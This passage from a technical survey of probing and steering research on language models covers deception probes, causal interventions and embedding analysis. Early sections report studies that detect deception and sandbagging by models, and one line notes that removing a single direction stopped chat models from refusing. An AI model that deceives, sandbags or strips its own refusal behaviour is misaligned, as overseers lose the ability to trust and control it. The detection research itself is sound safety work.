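The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 3 percent. A repeat with Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0 percent. The result fits Noël's finding that a direction depends heavily on its prompts. It also means that collecting more facts is a poor way to improve this kind of probe.

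The default probe wrongly flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to a departure from the assigned role, while a probe trained on outright lies depends more on whether the statement is true.

A probe can even score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones when the deception is of a new kind. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes mainly on invented, exaggerated or incomplete answers. A logistic regression probe two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had an AUROC of 0.84 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. Its AUROC was 0.13 on a dataset in which the model falsely denies having dangerous knowledge. Reversing the probe's sign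 would give 0.87, so the probe does separate honest from deceptive responses. But finding out that the sign needs reversing requires some labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

The best training data and the best layer also changed with the test. At a shallower layer, a fifth of the way through the model, training on exaggerations worked best for the game and training on omissions for the denials of dangerous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts, probing the shallower layer gave a score of 0.64, and probing the deeper one gave 0.31. Training on a mixture of all the lie types never worked best, so adding variety to the training data does not guarantee a more general probe.

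A probe can transfer poorly to new datasets even when the activations contain the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these datasets, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

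To find directions that would transfer, Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose a small subset of the 100 directions, but they still fitted the probe on role-play alone. Using about 15 directions raised the score from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The original probe had put much of its weight on features specific to role-play, and leaving those out improved transfer.

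Finding the right directions without labels from the new dataset is harder. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and then to judge how likely the direction was to generalise. Keeping the 19 most promising directions gave 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging will probably still require labelled examples of it.

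## Whether a language model uses what a probe can read

A probe's accuracy measures decodability, which is how well a given kind of readout predicts a property from a representation on held-out data. Causal use means that the model's output depends on the information. Showing this requires changing the information and observing the output. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for a text's topic and another for its language, and the later layers don't use the language coordinate. A linear probe can identify the language perfectly, but changing that coordinate doesn't affect the model's output.

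### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They filtered a large collection of sentence pairs to those whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense.

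The probes did about equally well after either kind of training. A probe on the averaged word states of a BiLSTM, a type of network that predates transformers, identified tense with 82.8 percent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after ordinary training (chance is 50). Across four encoders and three properties (tense, whether the subject was singular, and whether the object was singular), the difference never exceeded 2.7 points.

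Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, the BiLSTM's accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 percent, which is still above chance. Whether tense had varied in training again made little difference.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test with an artificial task. Each input was a pair of strings of letters, and the right answer depended only on whether both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders kept less of this information, so some of what a probe finds may be there only because the model had spare capacity.

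The encoders are small and old by current standards. The tense labels were also imperfect, since the automatic sorting agreed with existing labels only 89 percent of the time. But one counterexample is enough to show that a probe can read a property accurately even when the task does not require it, though this does not establish whether the model uses the property.

### Removing information from a model

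Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to compare a model's behaviour with and without a property. Removing a property linearly works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Replace each activation h with h − (w·h)w, which gives every activation the same probe score of 0.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. If it still beats guessing, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.
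4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how its output changes.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, to see how much damage any removal of this size would cause.

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and the altered activation is (0.8, −0.6). The main finding of *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) was that an ordinary probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the property is to the model's task.

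If removing information from a representation leaves the output unchanged, the model did not need that information, in that form and at that place, to produce that output. The model may still use the property, because a second copy could survive in a nonlinear form or at another token, and later layers could recover the property from that copy. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a model does not need a property if it stays accurate while the property is suppressed. This is convincing only if the suppression is complete, and their own attempts did not fully suppress the properties.

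A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because removing a direction takes away part of any nuisance attribute that overlaps with it. Ravichander and colleagues therefore say that a drop does not establish that the property matters. The comparison with random directions helps, but it can't distinguish between two properties that share a direction.

Steering can show that adding a direction to the activations is enough to change the output, whereas removing the direction tests whether the output depends on it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the language. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, by contrast, erasing a decodable signal did some damage (3.6 percentage points), but steering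 along it did not correct the errors.

A steering experiment can also find no effect because it was unlikely to detect one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no systematic effect on how often the model told a rival the truth. The pushes were at most 8.6 percent of an activation's typical length. Without steering, the model never told the rival the truth, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

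### The best probe and the best steering direction

Researchers often steer a model with a direction they found by probing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept also best changes the output. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and studied two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

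They compared a whole family of directions. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the coordinates vary together among texts of the same class. For each λ above 0, the direction is

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w(λ) is the mean difference. When λ is small, the formula strongly favours coordinates that separate the classes with little variation inside each class. The result is a covariance-adjusted discriminant, which is close to what logistic regression finds under ideal conditions. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

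An example shows why the two ends can differ. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept (0 or 1) plus random noise with variance 1, and the second coordinate is the same noise alone. Then Δμ is (1, 0), τ is 1, and the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

| λ | Direction before scaling | AUROC as a probe | Shift in the first coordinate from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
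| Near 0 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| τ | (2, −1) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

The AUROCs hold if the noise is normally distributed. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise, which makes a better probe. But if the output depends only on the first coordinate, pushing along (1, −1) also changes the second, which doesn't affect the output and may disturb something unrelated.

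A fair comparison also requires choosing a suitable strength for each direction. Sadeghi and Becker steer by replacing h with h + a‖h‖w, where a is the strength and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Suppose direction A has twice the intended effect of direction B at the same strength, but four times the side effect. For small pushes, the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, and the side effect grows with the square of the strength. Doubling B's strength would therefore make both of its effects equal to A's, so A's apparent advantage came only from disturbing the model more.

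Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions' steering effects at the same level of side effect. They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds that the next word of a review would be positive rather than negative.

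Probing worked best at or near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, at a λ of 10τ or more, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. Steering with the best probe's direction had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness and 99 to 111 percent on sentiment. For sentiment, some directions between the best probe and the mean difference steered 27 to 56 percent better than the mean difference.

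Much of this contrast between the concepts arose because the probe and the steering used different texts. The sentiment probe was computed from the first 120 words of each review, while steering acted on a prompt with only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

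| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the gap on sentiment became large, and the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma. The last column overstates the gap for sentiment because the best probe on matched texts was no longer at τ; in Llama, it was at 32τ, much closer to the mean difference. The result for truthfulness in Gemma reversed, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when the prompt no longer included an instruction.

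The size of the gap therefore varies, but its sign is consistent. With matched texts, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in all six cases. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer, and in all four cases where the researchers could make the comparison by rotating activations instead of adding to them.

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the pattern with a simple calculation. It assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the output, so a direction's effect depends on its cosine with Δμ and on how hard a push the side-effect limit allows. The directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit allowed pushes along them that were only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six original cases, but not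 always how well it would work.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows and found a similar gap. A covariance-adjusted version of the mean difference separated the cases best but steered poorly, while the average of four logistic regression probes, one for each type of conflict, steered well. In both studies, the direction that separated the classes best was not the one that steered best, so anyone who wants to steer with a probe should first test how well it steers.

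### Transferring directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on 12,800 neutral texts, without any concept labels. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B converts it directly. To use A's probe w in B, they converted B's activations into approximate activations of A and scored those. If M is the matrix that maps B to A, this is the same as using the probe Mᵀw in B.

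They measured the transferred direction's performance as a share of the performance of B's own direction. For probes, they counted only performance above chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred probe has 0.88, the transferred probe keeps (0.88 − 0.5)/(0.96 − 0.5), or 83 percent. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent, and the transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. The probe kept a larger share than the mean difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

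These results suggest that the models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. All 12 involve the same three models, so a quirk of one model affects many of them. An AUROC close to 1 also hides differences between probes. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent, and their lead held in nine of the 12 comparisons. Some of the loss in steering may also be due to the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones.

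### Steering facts about categories

The gap between detecting and changing a concept can also vary between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" and "a dolphin is a cetacean". They used a linear map to approximate how a model gets from the activation for "Paris" to a later activation for "France", then inverted the map to find a "part of France" direction in the earlier activations.

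Accuracy was the share of items for which the correct category's direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation. To test causal use, they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the activation for "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more likely than "France". They called the success rate of these edits causality.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, causality | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, causality |
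|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the directions are nearly as accurate in Qwen3 14B as in the Llama model, but they change Qwen's answer only 12 percent of the time. This shows only that these directions give little control over the answer. Qwen must still use some information about what kind of animal a dolphin is, because Sakata and colleagues used only facts that the models could already answer correctly.

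Directions learned in one domain often still detected the same kind of fact accurately in another, but they lost most of their ability to change the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains had an accuracy of 0.66 and a causality of 0.36, compared with 0.75 and 0.56 for separate maps.

### The features behind a probe and behind an answer

Tiwari and colleagues analyzed a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly a small change in it would affect the answer of Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

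They then removed various parts of the activation and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18% |
| 16 features chosen by their alignment with the probe and how active they were | 18% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6 to 7% |
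| 16 random features | Less than 1% |

The model uses this probe's direction, or at least something that is lost when the direction is removed. The features most aligned with the probe may not be the ones behind this effect, since some of them are rarely active. In a more detailed test, removing the features high on both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The experiment covers one model and one layer.

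In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next tokens. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but barely changed the score, which was 101.8.

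Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output involve separate mechanisms. But they had sorted the features by which of the two each contributed to, so some separation was to be expected. Removing the features that contributed to both changed the next token in 38 percent of cases for toxicity and 67 percent for truthfulness. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features behind only the truthfulness score left that score unchanged, so the result did not replicate there. The next token is also a narrow test. After a toxic quotation in a report, for example, removing the toxicity features may not change the next word but could still change the next paragraph.

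### Shapes in arithmetic

Researchers sometimes go beyond single directions and claim that a model calculates with a shape, such as a helix on which it arranges numbers. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, divide such a claim into four parts and test each on the same activations:

- Decodability means that the average activation varies with the concept more than chance would explain.
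- Shape means that a named curve or surface fits the activations much better than a smooth trend does.
- Ownership means that the shape belongs to this concept and does not come from a related one.
- Causal use means that removing the shape's directions affects the answer more than removing random ones does.

Ownership matters in arithmetic because many quantities determine each other. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the final digit, so a probe for that digit could succeed by detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues remove the directions of related concepts and fit the shape again. They count the shape as owned if the evidence for it becomes stronger, and as inherited otherwise.

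The researchers gave three models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B) sums and products of numbers below 100, and read the activations at the equals sign. Each case was one concept in one model, at one layer and with one way of preparing the activations. Without preparation, 89 percent of the cases were decodable. Of the 1,330 cases they could test for ownership, only 253 were owned and 46 passed all four tests.

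The number 46 is so low mainly because the standards for ownership and shape are strict, so it isn't evidence that models rarely use what probes find. About 42 percent of the 1,330 cases passed the test of causal use, and inherited shapes passed it as often as owned ones. A quantity that another quantity determines, such as the final digit, will probably fail the ownership test even if the model depends on it.

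Removing all the directions a probe had found lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and removing only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points. The loss from removing all the directions was much smaller in Llama (5.0 points) than in GPT-J (15.4) or Pythia (18.1). Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model needs a concept would require removing every copy of it at once, but they intervened at only one token.

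### Cases where intervention confirms a probe

Probes can still help show what a model uses. Sakata and colleagues' directions changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer in 56 percent of cases, while random directions of the same length did so in 0.14 percent. Some changes also carried over to related facts. When the directions changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also began to rank Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. For changes of this kind, the model ranked the new country above the old one in 30 percent of cases, the new region in 56 percent and the new continent in 63 percent. The continent often changed when the country did not, so the model was probably not working out the region from the country and then the continent from the region.

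Sadeghi and Becker found that the probe also steered well for a third concept, whether the model had failed to answer a factual question correctly in six attempts. They allowed the three models to answer "I don't know". When wrong answers varied between attempts, steering along the mean difference increased the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, and steering along the probe's direction had 73 to 100 percent of that effect. A random direction with the same side effect added only 1 to 9 points. When the model consistently repeated the same wrong answer, steering along the mean difference added 2 to 5 points.

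A strong probe may be more likely to find a direction that the model uses. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will replace a correct answer with a wrong one after the user objects, then removed it at every layer.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in how often the model gave in | 95% interval |
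|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, lowering the rate from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters. Three models are too few to establish this, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap so much that their true effects could be the same. Sakata and colleagues' results for Qwen3 14B also show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee control. A weak probe is still a good reason to doubt that its direction will be useful, even if the probe passes an ordinary significance test, as Aamir and Bin Adil's weakest one would have.

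The method has worked better on other behaviours. Aamir and Bin Adil adapted it from Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing a single direction stopped chat models from refusing requests.

### When an intervention creates an unusual state

An intervention can change a model's output by putting the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cites a 2026 proof that steered activations leave the set of states that prompts can reach. The output may then show how the model reacts to an unusual state and reveal little about how it normally works. In one experiment in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 98.3 percent of the steered outputs were repetition loops, yet an automatic checker gave them a score of 0.276.

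Even if the model still writes fluently after a probe's direction is removed, a change in its output doesn't show that it used the concept. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) when a concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. The later layers ignore the first coordinate, so they don't use the concept, but they respond strongly to the second coordinate, which is always 0 on ordinary texts. A probe with the direction (0.71, 0.71) classifies every text correctly. Removing that direction from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the second coordinate is no longer 0 and the output changes.

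Kumar and colleagues point out that comparisons with random directions do not rule out such a dormant pathway. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would hardly affect the second coordinate. A mean difference would avoid the problem in this example because it points along the first coordinate only. The risk is greater when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output, and perhaps also when they use covariance-adjusted probes, which can heavily weight coordinates that barely vary.

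Several checks can make it less likely that an unusual state explains the result. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, every answer was still "True" or "False", and removing the 16 features high on both rankings took away only 5.7 percent of an activation's length on average. Sadeghi and Becker's limit on side effects serves a similar purpose, although they warn that a push that hardly affects neutral text may still disrupt the task.

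Another approach is to copy values from a real run on a different input, as Kumar and colleagues did in some of their tests. The model does produce each copied part, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Editing the input text avoids unnatural activations altogether, but an edit usually changes more than one property, which makes it harder to tell which one affected the output.

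## When findings about embeddings hold for a model's internal computation

A probe on an embedding shows what someone can read from a vector after it has left the model. Researchers would often like to go further and conclude, for example, that the language model behind the embedding keeps track of a review's sentiment and uses it when it writes. That conclusion rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

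1. A readout can predict the property from the embedding. This takes good accuracy on new texts, and better accuracy than a baseline such as word counts.
2. A readout can predict the property from the activations of the source model, the language model that developers turned into the embedding model. This takes a new probe, fitted to the source model's own activations at a stated layer and token position.
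3. Later layers can read the property. This takes an experiment that changes the property in an activation and finds a change in what later layers add. A transformer carries the old vector forward, so a change that no layer had read would still show up further on.
4. The model's output depends on the property. This takes a change in the output after such an intervention, with checks that the model is not simply reacting to damage.

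### From an embedding back to its source model

Developers usually make an embedding model by contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. This can change what a given readout, such as the similarity between two vectors, recovers. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested whether an embedding model puts a text closer to one that keeps its facts than to a near-copy with an altered fact. The original model did so in 0.42 percent of cases, and after contrastive training on this problem it did so in 29.37 percent. Both versions came from the same model, so neither percentage is a property of that model.

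Embedding scores can also be similar when the source models differ greatly. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with versions of the same models that had undergone reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves reasoning. They gave both models in each pair the same contrastive training. On the multilingual version of MTEB, the gaps between the resulting embeddings ranged from −0.19 to +0.06 points.

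Chan and colleagues call the embedding models statistically identical, which is a little too strong. One pair differed by 0.67 points on code tasks, where the standard deviation over three training runs was only 0.03. But the differences are tiny and go in both directions, so nobody could tell from these scores which source model was better at reasoning.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave a different result in the one pair tested. The multilingual score fell from 53.50 to 41.47, while the scores for code and for queries that require reasoning rose slightly. Which of the two source models ranked higher by its embeddings would therefore depend on the benchmark.

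Chan and colleagues explain the near-ties by comparing the models' vectors directly. Reinforcement learning changed which texts were nearest neighbours but mostly preserved the overall arrangement of the vectors, and a linear probe fitted to one model's vectors still worked on the other's. Contrastive training did not undo the change in neighbours, but it brought the two models' vectors closer together.

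Conversely, one source model can produce embeddings of different quality. *Pooling and Attention* (Tang and Yang, 2024) trained Mistral-7B in five ways on the same 1.4 million examples. The simplest version kept the model's backward-only attention and used the last token's vector. A second let every token attend to the whole text and used a trained pooling layer to combine all the model's layers. The second version scored higher on semantic similarity (by 0.017) and retrieval (by 0.023) but lower on classification (by 0.014) and clustering (by 0.025), all statistically significant differences. It is also further from the source model, because it changes the attention.

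Pooling can create information that no single activation contains. Suppose each token's activation records only whether that word is positive (1), negative (−1) or neutral (0). Averaging the activations over a review shows whether positive words outnumber negative ones, but the model never computes this itself. Pooling can also destroy information, such as word order. If activations recorded only the words, "the linguist will see the chef" and "the chef will see the linguist" would have the same average. In a real transformer, attention may already have counted the words or recorded their order, and a probe on single tokens can test this.

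Unlike an embedding, a language model's last-layer vector is also used to predict the next token. *Text2Token* (2025) compared a text's vector with the tokens in the model's vocabulary before and after training for embedding. The closest tokens changed significantly, and for one text they came to include related words that the text did not contain, such as "drums". A direction found in an embedding may therefore not mean the same thing in the source model.

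### One account of both kinds of vector

For simple sentences, there is good evidence that embeddings and activations share some structure. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested an old proposal that networks store a sentence as a set of fillers (such as words) in roles (such as subject and object). In this proposal, each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Multiplying every coordinate of f by every coordinate of r gives a table that binds the filler to its role, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

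Let "linguist" be (1, 2) and "chef" be (3, 1), and let the roles of subject and object be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table for "the linguist will see the chef", leaving out the verb, has (1, 2) as its first column and (3, 1) as its second. Swapping the two people swaps the columns, whereas adding the word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) returns the first column, which is the subject. This multiplication is linear, so linear probes should work on a network that stores sentences this way.

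Zhang and McCoy fitted the account to frozen networks. They learned filler and role vectors, plus a linear map that turns the table into an approximation of the network's own vector. They tried it on three kinds of representation:

- The first was the final encoder state of small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. The approximation explained 94 percent of the variation on average, and the networks' decoders worked almost perfectly (99.97 percent) when they received it instead of the real state.
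- The second was sentence embeddings for 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". For three embedding models, the approximation explained 90 to 94 percent of the variation.
- The third was the last-layer activation at the full stop of the same sentences. For three language models, it explained 64 to 74 percent.

In the Qwen3 family, the share explained was 90 percent for the 8-billion-parameter embedding model and 71 percent for the language model of the same size. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language model's activations fit less well because nobody trained them to represent sentences. Because all the sentences follow one template and differ only in subject, verb and object, the unexplained 29 percent must come from particular combinations of words or from an imperfect fit.

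They then built linear probes from the fitted account, without training them on labels. Each probe reverses the linear map, extracts the filler for one role and compares it with the known words. The constructed probes were mostly close to trained ones in accuracy, for both embeddings and activations. With EmbeddingGemma, both kinds of probe identified subjects, verbs and objects at least 99.8 percent of the time. But with ModernBERT, the constructed probe for subjects reached 89.6 percent, compared with 99.3 percent for the trained one.

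The good fit does not by itself show that the networks reuse one filler vector for "chef" in both roles. The fitted filler vectors have at least 128 coordinates for only 82 words, which is enough to reproduce any list of unrelated vectors for "chef as subject" and "chef as object". A better test left some combinations out of training, such as "artist" as a subject, and then used the account to predict the embeddings of sentences that contain them. The predictions explained 95 percent of the variation, compared with 97 percent for combinations included in training. This is strong evidence of shared structure in embeddings, but Zhang and McCoy did not run the test on the language models' activations.

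Zhang and McCoy tested whether the language models' output depends on the structure. The prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should lead to "linguist". Standard activation patching copies an activation from this prompt into a run with a different subject, such as "actor", and measures how far the answer moves towards "linguist". Zhang and McCoy replaced the copied activation with one calculated from the difference between the two fillers. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the two methods correlated at more than 0.999 in all three language models.

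Patching works at only a few positions, so the many cases in which neither method has an effect probably inflate this correlation. The result still shows that the answer depends on information about the subject and that the account predicts the relevant change in the activation. But a list with a separate, unrelated vector for each word in each role would predict the same change, so patching cannot show whether the models reuse fillers.

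### Do later layers read activations linearly?

A probe is more informative about a model if the model's own components read activations the same way the probe does. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes succeed on transformers for this reason. Two components that read activations linearly are the final matrix, which produces the next-token scores, and the matrix that determines what attention passes to other positions.

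Their theorem concerns properties that such a component can read with the same weights in every text. Let w be the weights and h(c) the activation for text c. If the readings for two texts are equal, then

w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

The activations can therefore differ only in ways that don't affect this readout. Whatever the component reads must lie along a direction that stays the same across texts, and researchers can look for that direction with a linear probe.

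The proof is sound for the properties it covers, but Saurez and colleagues define those as properties a linear component can recover. The theorem therefore doesn't show that most of what a model uses is linearly decodable, or that a component reads every direction a probe finds.

Transformers also contain nonlinear components. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the property is that they differ. No cut-off on a weighted sum of a and b can identify this property. A feedforward block can identify it by adding max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), which gives 1 if the coordinates differ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can therefore decode the property after the block but not before it, even though the block computed the property from the earlier activation.

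Attention is nonlinear in another way, because the score that determines where a token gets information from is a product of two activations. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not cover this score. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama also rescale each vector before a component uses it. This is a smaller problem, because dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of w·h.

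Saurez and colleagues tested the role of linear components by training a small transformer on modular division with a small neural network in place of its final matrix. The model was correct about 95 percent of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was correct only about 20 percent of the time. In some training runs the activations formed a circular pattern instead, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear final step therefore does seem to constrain the last layer. The experiment also shows how a linear probe can fail on earlier layers of an ordinary transformer, where nonlinear blocks also use the activations.

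One of Zhang and McCoy's small networks, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) that reads a sequence one token at a time, reversed every test sequence correctly. A linear probe on its final encoder state identified the first token only 58.7 percent of the time. The decoder received only that state and still produced the right token, so a mediocre probe score does not mean that the rest of the model lacks access to the information.

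Saurez and colleagues also used the theorem to develop a method for finding directions without labels. If the property "France" always lies along one direction, the activation for the word "France" should give that direction, which should also detect the property in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They compared this method with the model's own output, taken as the class name to which the model assigned the highest probability after the text.

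| Model | Task | Accuracy from word directions | Accuracy from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Countries | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Emotions | 52.4% | 68.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Countries | 81.4% | 33.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Emotions | 50.2% | 75.2% |

For emotions, the output is more accurate than the directions, so the models must use information that the directions do not capture. For countries in Mistral, the directions are far more accurate than the output, so the activations contain information that this prompt does not elicit, though a different one might. The word-direction figures are also somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of the model's many attention heads (the units that make up an attention block).

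Gradients offer a more direct check on what later layers respond to. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, calculated how small changes to an activation would affect the error in predicting the next token. They then measured how much of this sensitivity lies in the directions that a probe uses. If a probe uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions, it would capture 1 percent of the sensitivity by chance. A share of 4 percent is two doublings above chance, so the probe scores 2. Their measure, Concept Energy, is this score minus the score of a probe trained on random labels for each word.

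Wang and colleagues followed 12 properties, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. After the first few dozen steps, Concept Energy was positive in about nine tenths of their measurements. Later layers are therefore usually more sensitive to a probe's directions than chance or memorised words would explain. They warn against taking this as evidence that a model uses the property, because a probe's directions may also contain other properties that occur with it.

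### Prominent features and useful features

A feature can account for most of the variance in a representation without being more important to the model. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to output two independent yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned to output both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

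Similarity scores and plots of the main directions of variation would therefore mostly show the easy feature, much as tone hid topic in the earlier clustering example. A linear probe could still recover both features perfectly, because the network's final step is linear.

Comparisons between networks have the same bias. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even two networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other.

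The gap in variance arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Hard features also have several possible solutions that no linear map can convert into each other, which spreads their variance over more directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found that a feature's frequency and its position in the input had similar effects. It also warns that sparse autoencoders may neglect some features that matter to a model, because their training rewards reconstructing whatever varies most.

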